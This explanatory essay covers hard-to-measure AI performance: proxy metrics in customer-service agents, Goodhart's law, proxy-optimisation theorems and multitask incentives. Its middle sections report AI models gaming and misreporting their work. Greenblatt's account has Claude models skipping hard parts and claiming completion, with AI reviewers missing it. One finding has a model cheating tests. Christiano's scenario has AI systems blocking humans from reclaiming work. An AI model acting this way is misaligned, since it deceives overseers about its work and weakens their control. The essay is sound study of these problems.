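# AI performance that is hard to measure: long-run outcomes and obligations to people

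## What makes some kinds of performance hard to measure

Performance is hard to measure when no quick, cheap and widely accepted test can establish how good the work is. Teachers, doctors and managers have argued about this problem for generations. It now also affects artificial intelligence (AI), because developers train AI systems to earn high scores, then use scores to choose between versions and to sell the one they choose. Much of what people want from the work is never scored, such as whether an explanation suits the listener, whether a patient is still well next year, or whether a secret stays secret. People often claim that AI fails most reliably in these areas. They may be right, but the claim combines several difficulties that have different causes and perhaps different solutions.

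A performance dimension is one respect in which work can be better or worse, such as speed, correctness or loyalty. A specification states a goal exactly enough for someone to train or judge a system by it. When nobody can write a specification, people usually use a proxy, which is a quantity they measure or reward in place of the thing they want.

### A customer-service agent

Suppose a company's support desk uses an AI agent, a language model that can chat with customers, look up accounts and issue refunds. The company scores the agent on the number of tickets it closes. The company also wants correct answers, customers who stay, and to keep any promises the agent makes in its name, but the score includes none of these. The agent could raise its count by giving quick wrong answers, wearing people down until they go away, or promising refunds that nobody will send.

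Real firms use scores much like this one. Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, charges $0.99 for each resolution. It counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more. According to Intercom's help page, a customer who is frustrated with the answer and walks away counts as an "assumed resolution", which Intercom bills for. However, Fin hands the conversation to a human, free of charge, when it detects frustration, and Intercom cancels the charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation. The rule is looser for phone calls, which count as resolved if the caller has heard one answer and the line then drops for any reason.

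In TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem*, the analyst Craig Durr says that only the customer knows whether the problem went away, and the customer has left. Vendors therefore count a problem as resolved when the customer goes silent, doesn't escalate, or doesn't make contact again within some window, so they can't distinguish a customer who gave up from a satisfied one. Durr adds that Zendesk, another vendor, treats 72 hours of silence as a resolution. Zendesk's own documentation gives a somewhat stricter rule, under which an AI evaluation must also find the bot's response relevant, but a relevant response can still be incorrect.

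An AI agent's resolution rate depends on what counts as a resolution, as Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) shows. Until May 2026, the company's headline rate counted only "verified" resolutions, where additional signals confirmed a complete and satisfactory outcome. It now also counts "contained" ones, where the agent handled the request and no human stepped in. If 35 of 100 conversations are verified and 15 are contained, the rate rises from 35% to 50% with no change in how well customers are served. Zendesk told its clients to expect a rise, bills only for verified resolutions, and applies the new definitions to conversations up to two years back, so its dashboard uses the same definitions throughout that period. But a manager who compared June's rate with a report saved in April, before the change, would see an apparent improvement that came only from the new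 definition.

The company could measure more than closures. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents of Nubank, a financial company with over 100 million users. Nubank tracks the share of requests that customers settle without a human. To gauge satisfaction, it also asks customers immediately after the chat whether they would recommend the service. There is usually a trade-off between the two measures, since a firm can raise satisfaction by passing hard cases and angry customers to people. In Nubank's card-delivery deployment, both rose compared with earlier agents, satisfaction by 37 percentage points and self-service by 29, though satisfaction was still 10 points below that of expert human staff. These gains count against any simple claim that AI fails wherever quality is hard to measure. But neither measure would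 detect a false promise that the customer still believed when answering the question.

The length of a conversation is also a poor guide to how well an agent handles a complaint. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures* (2026) tested agents on simulated complaining customers and found that weaker agents lost them early, but an agent could also keep a customer talking for many turns without getting closer to a resolution. Fortune (2025) reported that the chief executive of Klarna, a payments company, said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service and that quality had suffered. This is one executive's remark, with no figures to support it, but it describes the same mistake of relying on a poor proxy for quality.

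The company can't easily design a better score because some of the quality it wants is hard to put into words, some results come late, and some of its obligations depend on what it has told particular people.

### Quality that experts recognise but cannot write down

An experienced support manager can tell at once which of two replies to a furious customer is better. Asked for the rule, the manager might say to acknowledge the problem, avoid grovelling and get to the point, which is correct but incomplete. An agent can meet all of these criteria and still write a reply that grates, because they leave out other things the manager responded to, including how this customer wrote and how a second apology would sound after the first. A written list of criteria like this, often with weights, is called a rubric. Adding criteria helps for a while, but then they start to depend on each other (brevity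 is good unless the customer asked for an explanation, for example), and the rubric never fully captures the manager's judgment.

In a checkable task, people can establish success quickly, with little effort or dispute. For example, they can check whether a card has arrived. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and competent judges may disagree about whether it succeeded.

One can at least measure the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues require a minimum level of agreement between human raters before they trust automated grades. A standard measure is Cohen's kappa:

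κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two managers each approve 80% of replies and agree on 80% of them. By chance alone, they would both approve 64% and both reject 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Gupta and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as grounds for confidence.

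The easiest way to raise kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, is to ask about something less interesting. Two raters will agree almost perfectly on whether a reply contains an apology, but much less on whether the apology was appropriate.

### Results that arrive late

A long-run outcome is a result that appears weeks, months or years after the action that caused it. This delay prevents specification even when everyone agrees on what success would be, such as customers staying.

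Long-run outcomes are hard to measure partly because feedback on them is scarce. A support desk that handles 1,000 conversations a day collects 365,000 ticket scores in a year, but in that time it finds out only once whether each customer left.

Long-run outcomes also have many possible causes. A customer who leaves in November may have talked to the AI agent twice and to a human once, and may have seen a price rise and a rival's offer between those conversations. The company could isolate the agent's effect by randomly assigning customers to two different agents, but the experiment would have to be large. If 20% of customers leave in an ordinary year and the worse agent raises that to 21%, a standard calculation calls for roughly 25,600 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each customer would have to stay with the same agent all year.

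That last condition is hard to meet because the system keeps changing. Say the company wants to know who remains after 12 months, and its supplier releases a new model every three months, starting in month 0. The first 12-month result arrives in month 12, when the fifth model goes live, but it describes the first model. If engineers use that result to improve the sixth model, released in month 15, they will find out whether it helped in month 27.

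So firms turn to a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that they hope will predict the later one. The question Nubank asks after the chat can serve as one. How well a surrogate predicts the later outcome has to be tested, and the answer may differ between a lost card and a disputed debt.

### Duties to particular people

The reply "Your refund will arrive within ten working days" is accurate and polite for most customers. But if the agent told a customer on Monday that the money would come by Friday, the same reply under the same refund policy breaks a promise. A grader who sees only the reply has to give both cases the same mark, so one of the marks will be wrong.

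Loyalty, confidentiality and keeping one's word are relational obligations, which are duties that someone owes to a particular person or party because of a relationship, a promise or a role. To specify them, the company would need the history of its dealings with each person, and would then have to judge what those dealings committed it to. For example, it would have to decide whether saying "we'll sort this out for you" promised anything.

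Companies can track some obligations with ordinary records. Nubank's design rules out "incorrect promises" and lets the agent confirm an action only after the underlying system reports explicit success. A company could go further by logging every refund date its agent mentions and checking a week later whether the money went out, which would make one part of promise-keeping checkable. Other obligations are harder to log. A breach of confidence may produce no complaint because the person it harmed never hears of it. Average satisfaction scores also miss the fact that obligations are owed to particular people. A customer who was promised something by Friday can release the company from that deadline, but other customers can't, however satisfied they are. Law and ethics have long treated agents' duties this way, and AI does not remove those duties. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation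 Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) cites a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada liable for incorrect fare guidance from its AI assistant.

### How scores enter AI development

None of this would matter much if scores only described finished systems. They also shape the systems, mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, give the standard formulation. Training looks for the policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises

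J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action a in situation s at step t, E is an average over what might happen, and γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. A broken promise that never enters r adds nothing to the sum and takes nothing away.

Where does r come from? For fuzzy tasks it has often come from human ratings. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each reply a number, and the usual assumption is that the gap between the numbers fixes the odds:

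P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person would prefer either reply, and a gap of 2 means about an 88% chance that they would prefer the higher-scored one. The trained reward model can then score millions of replies that no human reads, and those scores become the reward.

Asking raters to choose between two replies helps with part of the tacit-quality problem, because nobody has to write down the rule for what makes a reply good. It helps much less with delay or obligation. A rater typically spends minutes on a pair and knows only what is on the screen. If one reply promises a refund by Friday and the other admits that it may take three weeks, many raters would prefer the first, even though they can't yet know whether the refund will arrive on time.

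Developers don't need raters for tasks that a program can check. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs tests on a piece of code, and awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), describes this in terms of how far an AI can "practice" a task. The practice environment has to allow a fresh start and many attempts, and it has to supply a reward. Fresh starts are difficult in customer service because nobody can rerun a complaint with the same customer in the same mood. Developers can use simulated customers instead, but the quality of the practice depends on how closely they resemble real ones.

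Scores also enter by a route that involves no training at all. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and both developers and buyers use benchmarks to choose between models. Suppose a developer builds ten versions of the support agent and ships the one with the best benchmark result. If the ten differ in how well they keep promises and the benchmark has no promises in it, the developer gets a promise-keeper only by luck, or because that virtue happens to go along with the tested skills. (It might. That is one of the things in dispute.)

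Meimandi and colleagues reviewed 84 papers on evaluating AI agents, from January 2023 to April 2025. Technical measures such as task success appeared in 83% of them, human-centred measures such as trust in 30%, and any measurement over time in only 5%. They warn that companies may run private evaluations that the review could not count. The field has also changed since then. Even so, *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports a similar finding from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that testing before release gets far more resources and attention than monitoring afterwards.

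Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, a wording that Strathern (1997) helped to spread in *'Improving ratings'*. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the law began as a "jocular footnote" he wrote for a 1975 conference while he was an economist at the Bank of England. He had noticed that statistical relationships between money and the economy broke down most clearly for whichever definition of money a central bank had chosen as its indicator.

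On a support desk, the number of closed tickets may track the number of solved problems quite well as long as nobody trains or pays an agent based on it. Goodhart's law alone doesn't determine how fast or how far the two will diverge once someone does, which is a separate mathematical question.

### Hard, expensive and impossible

People often use "unmeasurable" for three situations that call for different responses.

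Sometimes a sound way to measure performance exists but is expensive. Examples include the trial with 25,600 customers in each group and phoning every customer whose ticket closed without a reply from them. A company that declines to do these things is choosing not to spend the money, which may be sensible.

Performance is hard to measure when people don't agree on a procedure for judging it. Two good managers may rank the same replies differently, and a bigger budget can pay for more rankings but can't settle which manager is right. Better definitions and better-trained raters can help, but they usually solve only part of the problem.

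Measurement is impossible when no procedure could produce the answer by the time somebody needs it. On the day a new model is released, nobody can observe how many customers it will have kept after a year. Nor can anyone observe whether a particular customer who left would have stayed if a human had answered, because the model answered instead. Randomly assigning customers to the model or a human can show the average effect across many customers, but not the effect on any one customer.

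Whether performance is impossible to measure or only expensive to measure depends on the question and on when it is asked. A 12-month result that is impossible to measure in March can be measured the following March, though doing so is expensive and the company may have stopped using the model by then. Checking whether a promise was kept is easy if it was written down with a date, but a vague assurance given over the phone may be impossible to reconstruct. It is misleading to call all such performance unmeasurable, because some of it could be measured with enough funding.

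### Three views of the failures

Suppose the support agent does close tickets well and break promises often. People who agree on that much still disagree about why.

According to the checkability view, AI systems become good at what their developers can check. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* states a strong form of this idea, that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If this view is right, a more capable model will improve more on tickets and factual answers than on retention and promises. Promise-keeping should catch up if the company logs the agent's promises and trains on the log.

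On the capability view, the agent breaks promises for the same reasons it gets answers wrong: it loses track of a long exchange, misreads what the customer needs, or fails to look up what it wrote on Monday. If this view is right, newer models should improve on all these dimensions of performance more or less together, including the ones nobody scores.

According to the obligation view, a duty to a person is the wrong kind of thing to add into a total and trade off against other goods. Its defenders expect part of the difficulty to remain even with better models and better logs, with failures concentrated where breaching a duty would raise the overall score or go unrecorded.

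The three views differ most clearly about a promise that nobody logged. On the checkability view, even a very capable agent will be unreliable about keeping it, while on the capability view, a good enough agent will keep it. On the obligation view, once the company extends the log to cover such promises, the agent will keep the ones in the log.

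## The view that AI fails where success cannot be checked

People who hold this view accept that AI can do very difficult work, such as proving theorems. They expect it to struggle with tasks where nobody can grade its attempts, including tasks that look easy to people, such as keeping a promise that nobody recorded.

### Trial and error favours goals that are easy to measure

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend (AI alignment), gave the best-known statement of this view in *What failure looks like* (2019). The essay begins with the example of getting a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. Someone with this goal can try many ways of persuading Bob and keep whatever works, or build a model that predicts his behaviour and use it to search for actions that end in a vote for Alice. These methods suit any goal that is easy to measure over a short time, but not the goal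 of helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice. It may take years to see whether her election leads to the kind of society Bob wants, so a helper can't make a thousand attempts and keep the best one, and has to understand why a piece of advice would be good for him.

The essay lists other such pairs. Reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and raising someone's reported satisfaction is easier to measure than helping them live a good life. People already pursue the measurable goal in each pair more effectively. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap because it can try far more strategies, and search far more possible actions, than people can. This search only helps if there is a way to tell good results from bad ones. A police department that tests ten ways of reducing complaints will probably settle on some form of better policing.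 If it can test ten million, it will also find ways to discourage people from complaining, and will adopt them if they reduce complaints further.

In Christiano's scenario, people at first notice such problems and improve the proxies or forbid particular abuses. But as automated systems multiply and interact, the repairs become too complicated for people to work out and must also be found by trial and error. Someone then has to score the repairs, again using something easy to measure. Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time.

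The essay offers no data, and an admiring reader wrote in a review beneath it that it is "light on concrete details". It explains how a failure could happen but gives no way to tell how far the process has gone.

### Would people notice, and would the systems learn better?

Critics of the essay point out that institutions have always chased bad measures and that society has coped. Christiano agrees that institutions have done this, and says machine learning amplifies the tendency. The dispute is about whether people would notice the harmful uses and stop them. On the whole, people have used computers where they helped and have continued to care about things that no computer measures. For example, George Dantzig, who invented a standard optimisation method in the 1940s, once used it to plan his own diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar, so he removed vinegar from the list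 of foods. The next included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he eventually returned to a sensible diet.

Dantzig's computer only made suggestions, though, so a silly answer did no harm. An AI agent acts, and it may have promised thousands of refunds before anyone reads a transcript. Its mistakes may also be much harder to spot than a suggestion of 500 gallons of vinegar. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave a further reply, about a world that has delegated its work to something like 100 billion AI employees. By then, he argued, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could block any attempt to take it back. He may be right about such a world, but that is no reason to think a company today can't notice a bad metric and drop it, as Klarna apparently did.

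A harder objection is that any AI general enough to do the damage is also general enough for people to teach it what they really want. To hold crime figures down for years despite journalists and angry citizens, a system would have to understand many things that nobody scores. A system with that much general understanding should also be able to follow a vague instruction, as a new employee can after a few examples.

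Defenders can answer that a system may understand a goal without acting on it. Training might produce a system that can describe exactly what its users want but still does whatever used to earn the reward. This answer is coherent, but it changes the worry. The problem would be that training tied the system's behaviour to something other than the intended goal, and no longer that nobody can express the goal, since the system already understands it. Evidence for this would be a system that describes the intended goal accurately when asked but otherwise departs from it.

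It is also unclear why measurability should be singled out, since machine learning struggles where data are scarce too. Governments measure national income carefully, but each country has at most a few hundred figures for AI to learn from, so AI might forecast recessions badly even though anyone can check the forecasts. Long-run outcomes such as customer retention are usually both hard to measure and short on data, so an AI system's poor performance on them doesn't by itself show which problem is responsible.

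### What it costs to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turned a similar idea into an economic model. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Instead of asking whether people can check a piece of work, they ask what checking would cost. They give every task a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and a cost to verify:

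c_H = w × t / S

Here w is an expert checker's wage, S is the checker's stock of experience, and t is the feedback latency, or how long it takes to learn the truth about the result.

By this formula, a result that takes 52 weeks to appear costs 52 times as much to verify as one that takes a week, even though the reviewer doesn't spend 52 times as long reading. Catalini and colleagues reason that the checker is liable for the outcome until it is known, and that this liability has a price. Experience lowers the cost, because experts can often foresee how a slow task will turn out, but they also earn more. If wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5, a checker with twice the experience earns about 2.8 times as much, and verification costs 41% more on balance.

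Firms automate a task when AI does it for less than a person's wage, and they can afford to verify it when checking costs less than they are willing to spend on safety. This gives four regimes of work. In a bank, they might look like this:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: confirming that a new card has arrived | Runaway Risk Zone: advising a customer on debts that will take years to repay |
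| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a cash machine | Pure Tacit Zone: deciding which country to expand into |

In the Runaway Risk Zone, a firm can produce work cheaply but can't afford to check whether it is good. Competition pushes the firm to use the work anyway, especially if other people will bear most of the cost of failure. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality because it enters the economy looking like useful output. One of their examples is an automated hedge fund that earns steady returns by building up exposure to a rare but ruinous risk, and so looks excellent on every measure until it collapses. MIT Sloan's account of the paper gives a more ordinary example, in which AI systems write more code than anyone can review line by line and companies often ship it anyway.

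The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to verify. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, AI is cheaper on 50, people can afford to verify 60, and 30 are in both groups. The gap is 50 − 60, or −10 points, yet 20 tasks are cheaper to automate and too expensive to verify. The paper acknowledges this and treats the size of that group as the real source of danger. In the simplified version of the model, doubling computing power makes AI cheaper on all 100 tasks. The gap rises to +40 points, and the number of unverified tasks doubles from 20 to 40. The number of verified tasks also doubles, from 30 to 60, so the unverified share of automated work stays at 40% and the average piece of AI work is no less trustworthy than before.

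Catalini and colleagues get that stronger result by adding assumptions about how checking declines. Junior staff become experts by doing routine work, so if AI takes over that work, there will be fewer experts later. Today's experts produce training data whenever they correct an AI system, which makes their own work cheaper to automate. Firms may also use AI to verify AI, which is cheap. But an AI checker with the same weaknesses as the AI it checks will approve its mistakes, so verification will appear to improve while more errors get through. The paper also describes ways to slow the decline, including better monitoring tools, simulated practice for junior staff, and systems that behave more cautiously when oversight weakens.

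These assumptions are plausible, but Catalini and colleagues have not calibrated the model against data, and its conclusions depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. In the simplified version, for example, the alignment of AI systems with human intentions settles at

T / (T + ηG)

where T is the share of human time that goes into oversight, G is the measurability gap when it is positive, and η is the speed at which unverified systems drift away from what people want. With T at 0.1 and G at 0.4, alignment settles at 20% if η is 1, and at 71% if η is 0.1. The model therefore shows how a shortage of checking could come to limit the value of AI, but not whether this is happening.

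The paper correctly points out that the first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. This fits the checkability view, but AI developers also had enormous amounts of text, images and code to train on.

### Work that looks finished

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, provides more direct evidence in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026. He had been giving large and difficult projects to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often leaving them to work unsupervised for long periods. The models frequently skipped the trickier parts of a project and then reported that they had finished. They oversold weak results and almost never expressed doubt about the quality of their own work. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks, on work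 other than ordinary software engineering, and where a program couldn't easily check the result.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it could handle several operations at once and stop partway through them. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed, because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. It said that it hadn't made the change only when Greenblatt asked whether it had.

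Greenblatt saw this pattern repeatedly. One model wrote a set of questions for an experiment and accidentally included part of the solution in them. When he asked to see some of the data, it showed him a tidy sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it identified the flaw immediately. Christiano's defenders need evidence of a system that can recognise the intended goal and still departs from it. This case may be an example, but asking about issues also prompts a model to look for them, so it may not have registered the flaw before he asked. Greenblatt is unsure how much of the pattern comes from the models' motives and how much from limited ability.

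He found that the models barely seemed to try on the tasks that are hardest to check, such as conceptual work and some writing. He suspects this has partly separate causes.

Greenblatt calls the main tendency apparent-success-seeking, meaning that a system makes its work look successful at the expense of actual success. He thinks it comes mostly from the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. If a system attempts the hardest part of a long report and fails, the grader can see the failure, but if it quietly leaves that part out, the grader may not notice. Skipping the risky parts will then earn higher marks on average than trying them, and training will reinforce the skipping. He doesn't think the models are deliberately sabotaging anything. He inferred his explanation from their behaviour, since he did not have access to Anthropic's training records.

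The evidence has limits, most of which he acknowledges. It comes mainly from one expert's use of two models on unusually demanding work, with no systematic count of failures or comparison group. His hard-to-check tasks tended to be long and difficult, so difficulty alone could explain the failures. Opus 4.6 left far fewer projects badly incomplete than Opus 4.5 did, and he credits this mostly to its ability to process more text at once, up to 1 million tokens (word fragments) rather than 200,000. That favours the capability view. But he also saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6, in well over half of attempts on some kinds of task, although he had started giving it harder work.

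He also tried separate AI reviewers. With instructions he tailored to each problem, reviewing and related measures solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. But the reviewers often accepted the misleading reports they were meant to check, sometimes even when he had specified the exact kind of cheating to look for. Their mistakes are a small example of the false confidence that Catalini and colleagues expect when AI verifies AI.

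Greenblatt gave a probability of about 70% that within a year, by April 2027, the behaviours he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about 45% that they would be almost completely gone. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He also thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree, programs can't help, and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. Companies have a strong commercial reason to fix the failures that customers notice, and less reason to fix the others.

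The forecasts apply to work that is as hard for the new models as his projects were for the old ones. If a new model completed all his old projects honestly, that would not be enough to show that the problem has gone. Someone would have to give it harder projects, close to the limit of what it can do.

### Errors that reviewers miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine the plan to have AI agents do alignment research and assess whether the next generation of AI is safe. Developers will train away many of the errors that people notice, and the researchers focus on those that remain.

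"Crisp" tasks are much like checkable ones. The rest are "fuzzy", but people can supervise some fuzzy tasks very well. Nobody can write down a complete rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people can almost always tell whether a photograph contains a bus, so developers can train AI systems on their answers. A "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" is one where human judgement is systematically flawed. An important example is deciding what a laboratory experiment implies about an AI system's behaviour in the outside world.

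The argument works only if the flaws are systematic. If reviewers make unrelated mistakes, a developer can average many ratings and most of the mistakes will cancel out. If they all make the same mistake, averaging preserves it and the AI learns it in training. Measures of agreement such as Cohen's kappa can't detect this, because reviewers who all make the same mistake agree perfectly.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. For example, suppose a system makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 50 errors in total. Now suppose training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it. That leaves 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones, of which reviewers will find 9. The system now makes half as many errors,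 but reviewers catch only 18% of them instead of 50%. Because the number they find has dropped by 82%, they will probably think the system has improved much more than it has.

In this example, even the number of undetected errors falls, from 50 to 41. Training would increase that number only if it also created new hidden errors, for instance by rewarding arguments that are wrong but persuasive. Bowkis and colleagues think errors could become harder to spot over time, and the misleading reports Greenblatt describes suggest how, but neither source measures how often this happens.

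AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Ten reports from copies of one AI system may all rest on the same false assumption, because the copies share the same training. Someone who treats the reports as independent evidence will be far too confident.

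In most fields, later results expose mistakes like these. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this process, because one overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Their argument is weaker for work where people have time to learn from mistakes. A bank that misjudges its support agent, for example, will lose some customers and can then investigate why.

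The paper offers little evidence that undetected errors are already accumulating. It cites Greenblatt's post as evidence of overselling, so the two works aren't independent evidence on that point. It also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. This shows that a model will game a score, but the tasks had automated tests, and the researchers caught the cheating.

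### What would count against the view

AI systems write well, although good writing is a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues say this is because people can judge writing reliably, so developers can train for it. But Greenblatt lists writing among the tasks where models barely seem to try. Both accounts can be right if readers judge the clarity of prose well but the soundness of difficult arguments poorly. Still, the disagreement shows a risk that proponents of the view will decide after seeing the results which tasks were easy to supervise, in which case no AI success could count against the view.

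A fair test would have to classify the tasks first. Researchers could give reviewers problems with known answers and label a type of task hard to supervise if the reviewers consistently get it wrong. Bowkis and colleagues suggest material such as tasks that only specialists can judge and research problems that scientists solved after the AI system's training data ended.

The researchers could then train a model using only the approval of non-specialists, and have specialists grade its work separately. If the checkability view is right, approval should rise faster than the specialists' grades, and the non-specialists should catch a shrinking share of the errors. If the specialists' grades rose just as fast, that would be strong evidence against the view, because the model would have improved at something that nobody involved in its training could check. The hard-to-supervise tasks would need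 to match the comparison tasks in difficulty, length and available training data. Otherwise, a difference in one of these could explain the result.

Ordinary use could also provide evidence. Auditors at a bank could search old recordings for promises that the bank's AI agent made but nobody logged, then check whether the bank kept them. If each new model kept more of these promises, and the improvement matched its progress on tasks that developers score, that would count against the view, unless developers had meanwhile found a new way to train for promise-keeping.

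## Why raising a score can lower what the score leaves out

Training an agent to close tickets doesn't have to make it worse at keeping promises, and may even help, since an agent that follows conversations better will also remember what it told the customer. The checkability view is much more worrying if training on a score damages what the score leaves out. Economists and computer scientists have proved that such damage can happen, under conditions that a real system may or may not meet.

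### A worked example

Suppose a support agent has 10 units of effort for each customer, which it can divide between speed and care. Care includes checking the answer and keeping any promises. The work is worth

V = √speed + √care

to the company. The square roots give diminishing returns, so the first unit of care adds 1 to the value and the tenth adds only about 0.16. The company scores speed alone.

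The agent starts with 3 units of effort on speed and 3 on care, and leaves 4 unused. Training then raises its speed, first by using the unused effort and later by taking effort from care.

| Speed (the score) | Care | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.46 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Training on the incomplete score works well up to (7, 3), where the value reaches 4.38, close to the best possible 4.47 at (5, 5). After that, the agent can only get faster by being less careful. The score keeps rising, but the value falls and ends below where it started. A manager who watched only the score would see steady improvement from 3 to 10.

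Most of the damage comes from cutting the last unit of care, which lowers the value to the company by 0.84, compared with 0.38 for cutting care from 3 units to 1. The company still gains overall if it stops training before care falls to about a tenth of a unit, though it should have stopped at (7, 3).

### The theorem behind the example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people care about, and assume that:

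- people want more of every attribute, other things being equal
- more of any attribute uses up more of a shared, limited resource
- each attribute has a lowest possible level
- the proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and rises with each of those
- the agent can move freely between affordable states, and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it will go.

The proof also assumes that value, cost and proxy change smoothly. Under these assumptions, if the agent settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If care were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase speed, and get a higher score, so the score wouldn't have been at its maximum.

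A second theorem shows when people end up worse off than before, which the first does not. It adds two conditions. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or bad, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Full optimisation then eventually pushes the value below any given level, if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The worked example illustrates only the first theorem, because care can't go below zero.

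Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a system that recommends content. Its value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being, and the squares of these four amounts can total at most 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers score only revenue and engagement quality, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. That is a loss if the system started with plenty of variety and well-being, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume.

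### Why an employer might pay a flat wage

Economists had already studied a similar problem with human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills the test covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance. If the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus is

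α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task adds to the burden of doing more of the other. The worker's dislike of uncertain pay is r, and the amount of noise in the measurement is σ².

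The numerator is the bonus's gain on the measured task minus its loss on the other task. For example, let B₁, C₁₁, C₂₂ and r·σ² all equal 1, and let C₁₂ be 0.5, so that the tasks compete for the worker's energy. If the unmeasured task is equally valuable (B₂ = 1), the best bonus is about 0.29, compared with 0.5 if the tasks didn't compete. If it is twice as valuable, the best bonus is zero. If it is three times as valuable, the employer should pay the worker to do *less* of the measured task. Better measurement wouldn't raise the bonus in the last two cases, because noise appears only in the denominator, so the best bonus for scores on a basic skills test can be zero even if the test is perfectly accurate.

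The sign of C₁₂ determines whether a bonus for the measured task helps or harms the unmeasured one. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach creative thinking, C₁₂ would be negative, and rewarding the measured task would help with both. At C₁₂ = −0.5, with B₂ back at 1, the best bonus would be about 0.86.

Rewarding measured work can reduce unmeasured work only if people do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a builder renovating a house will put in a certain amount of effort for a flat wage and doesn't mind how it is divided. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Even a small bonus for punctuality would make the builder put all that effort into finishing on time, so the flat wage is best.

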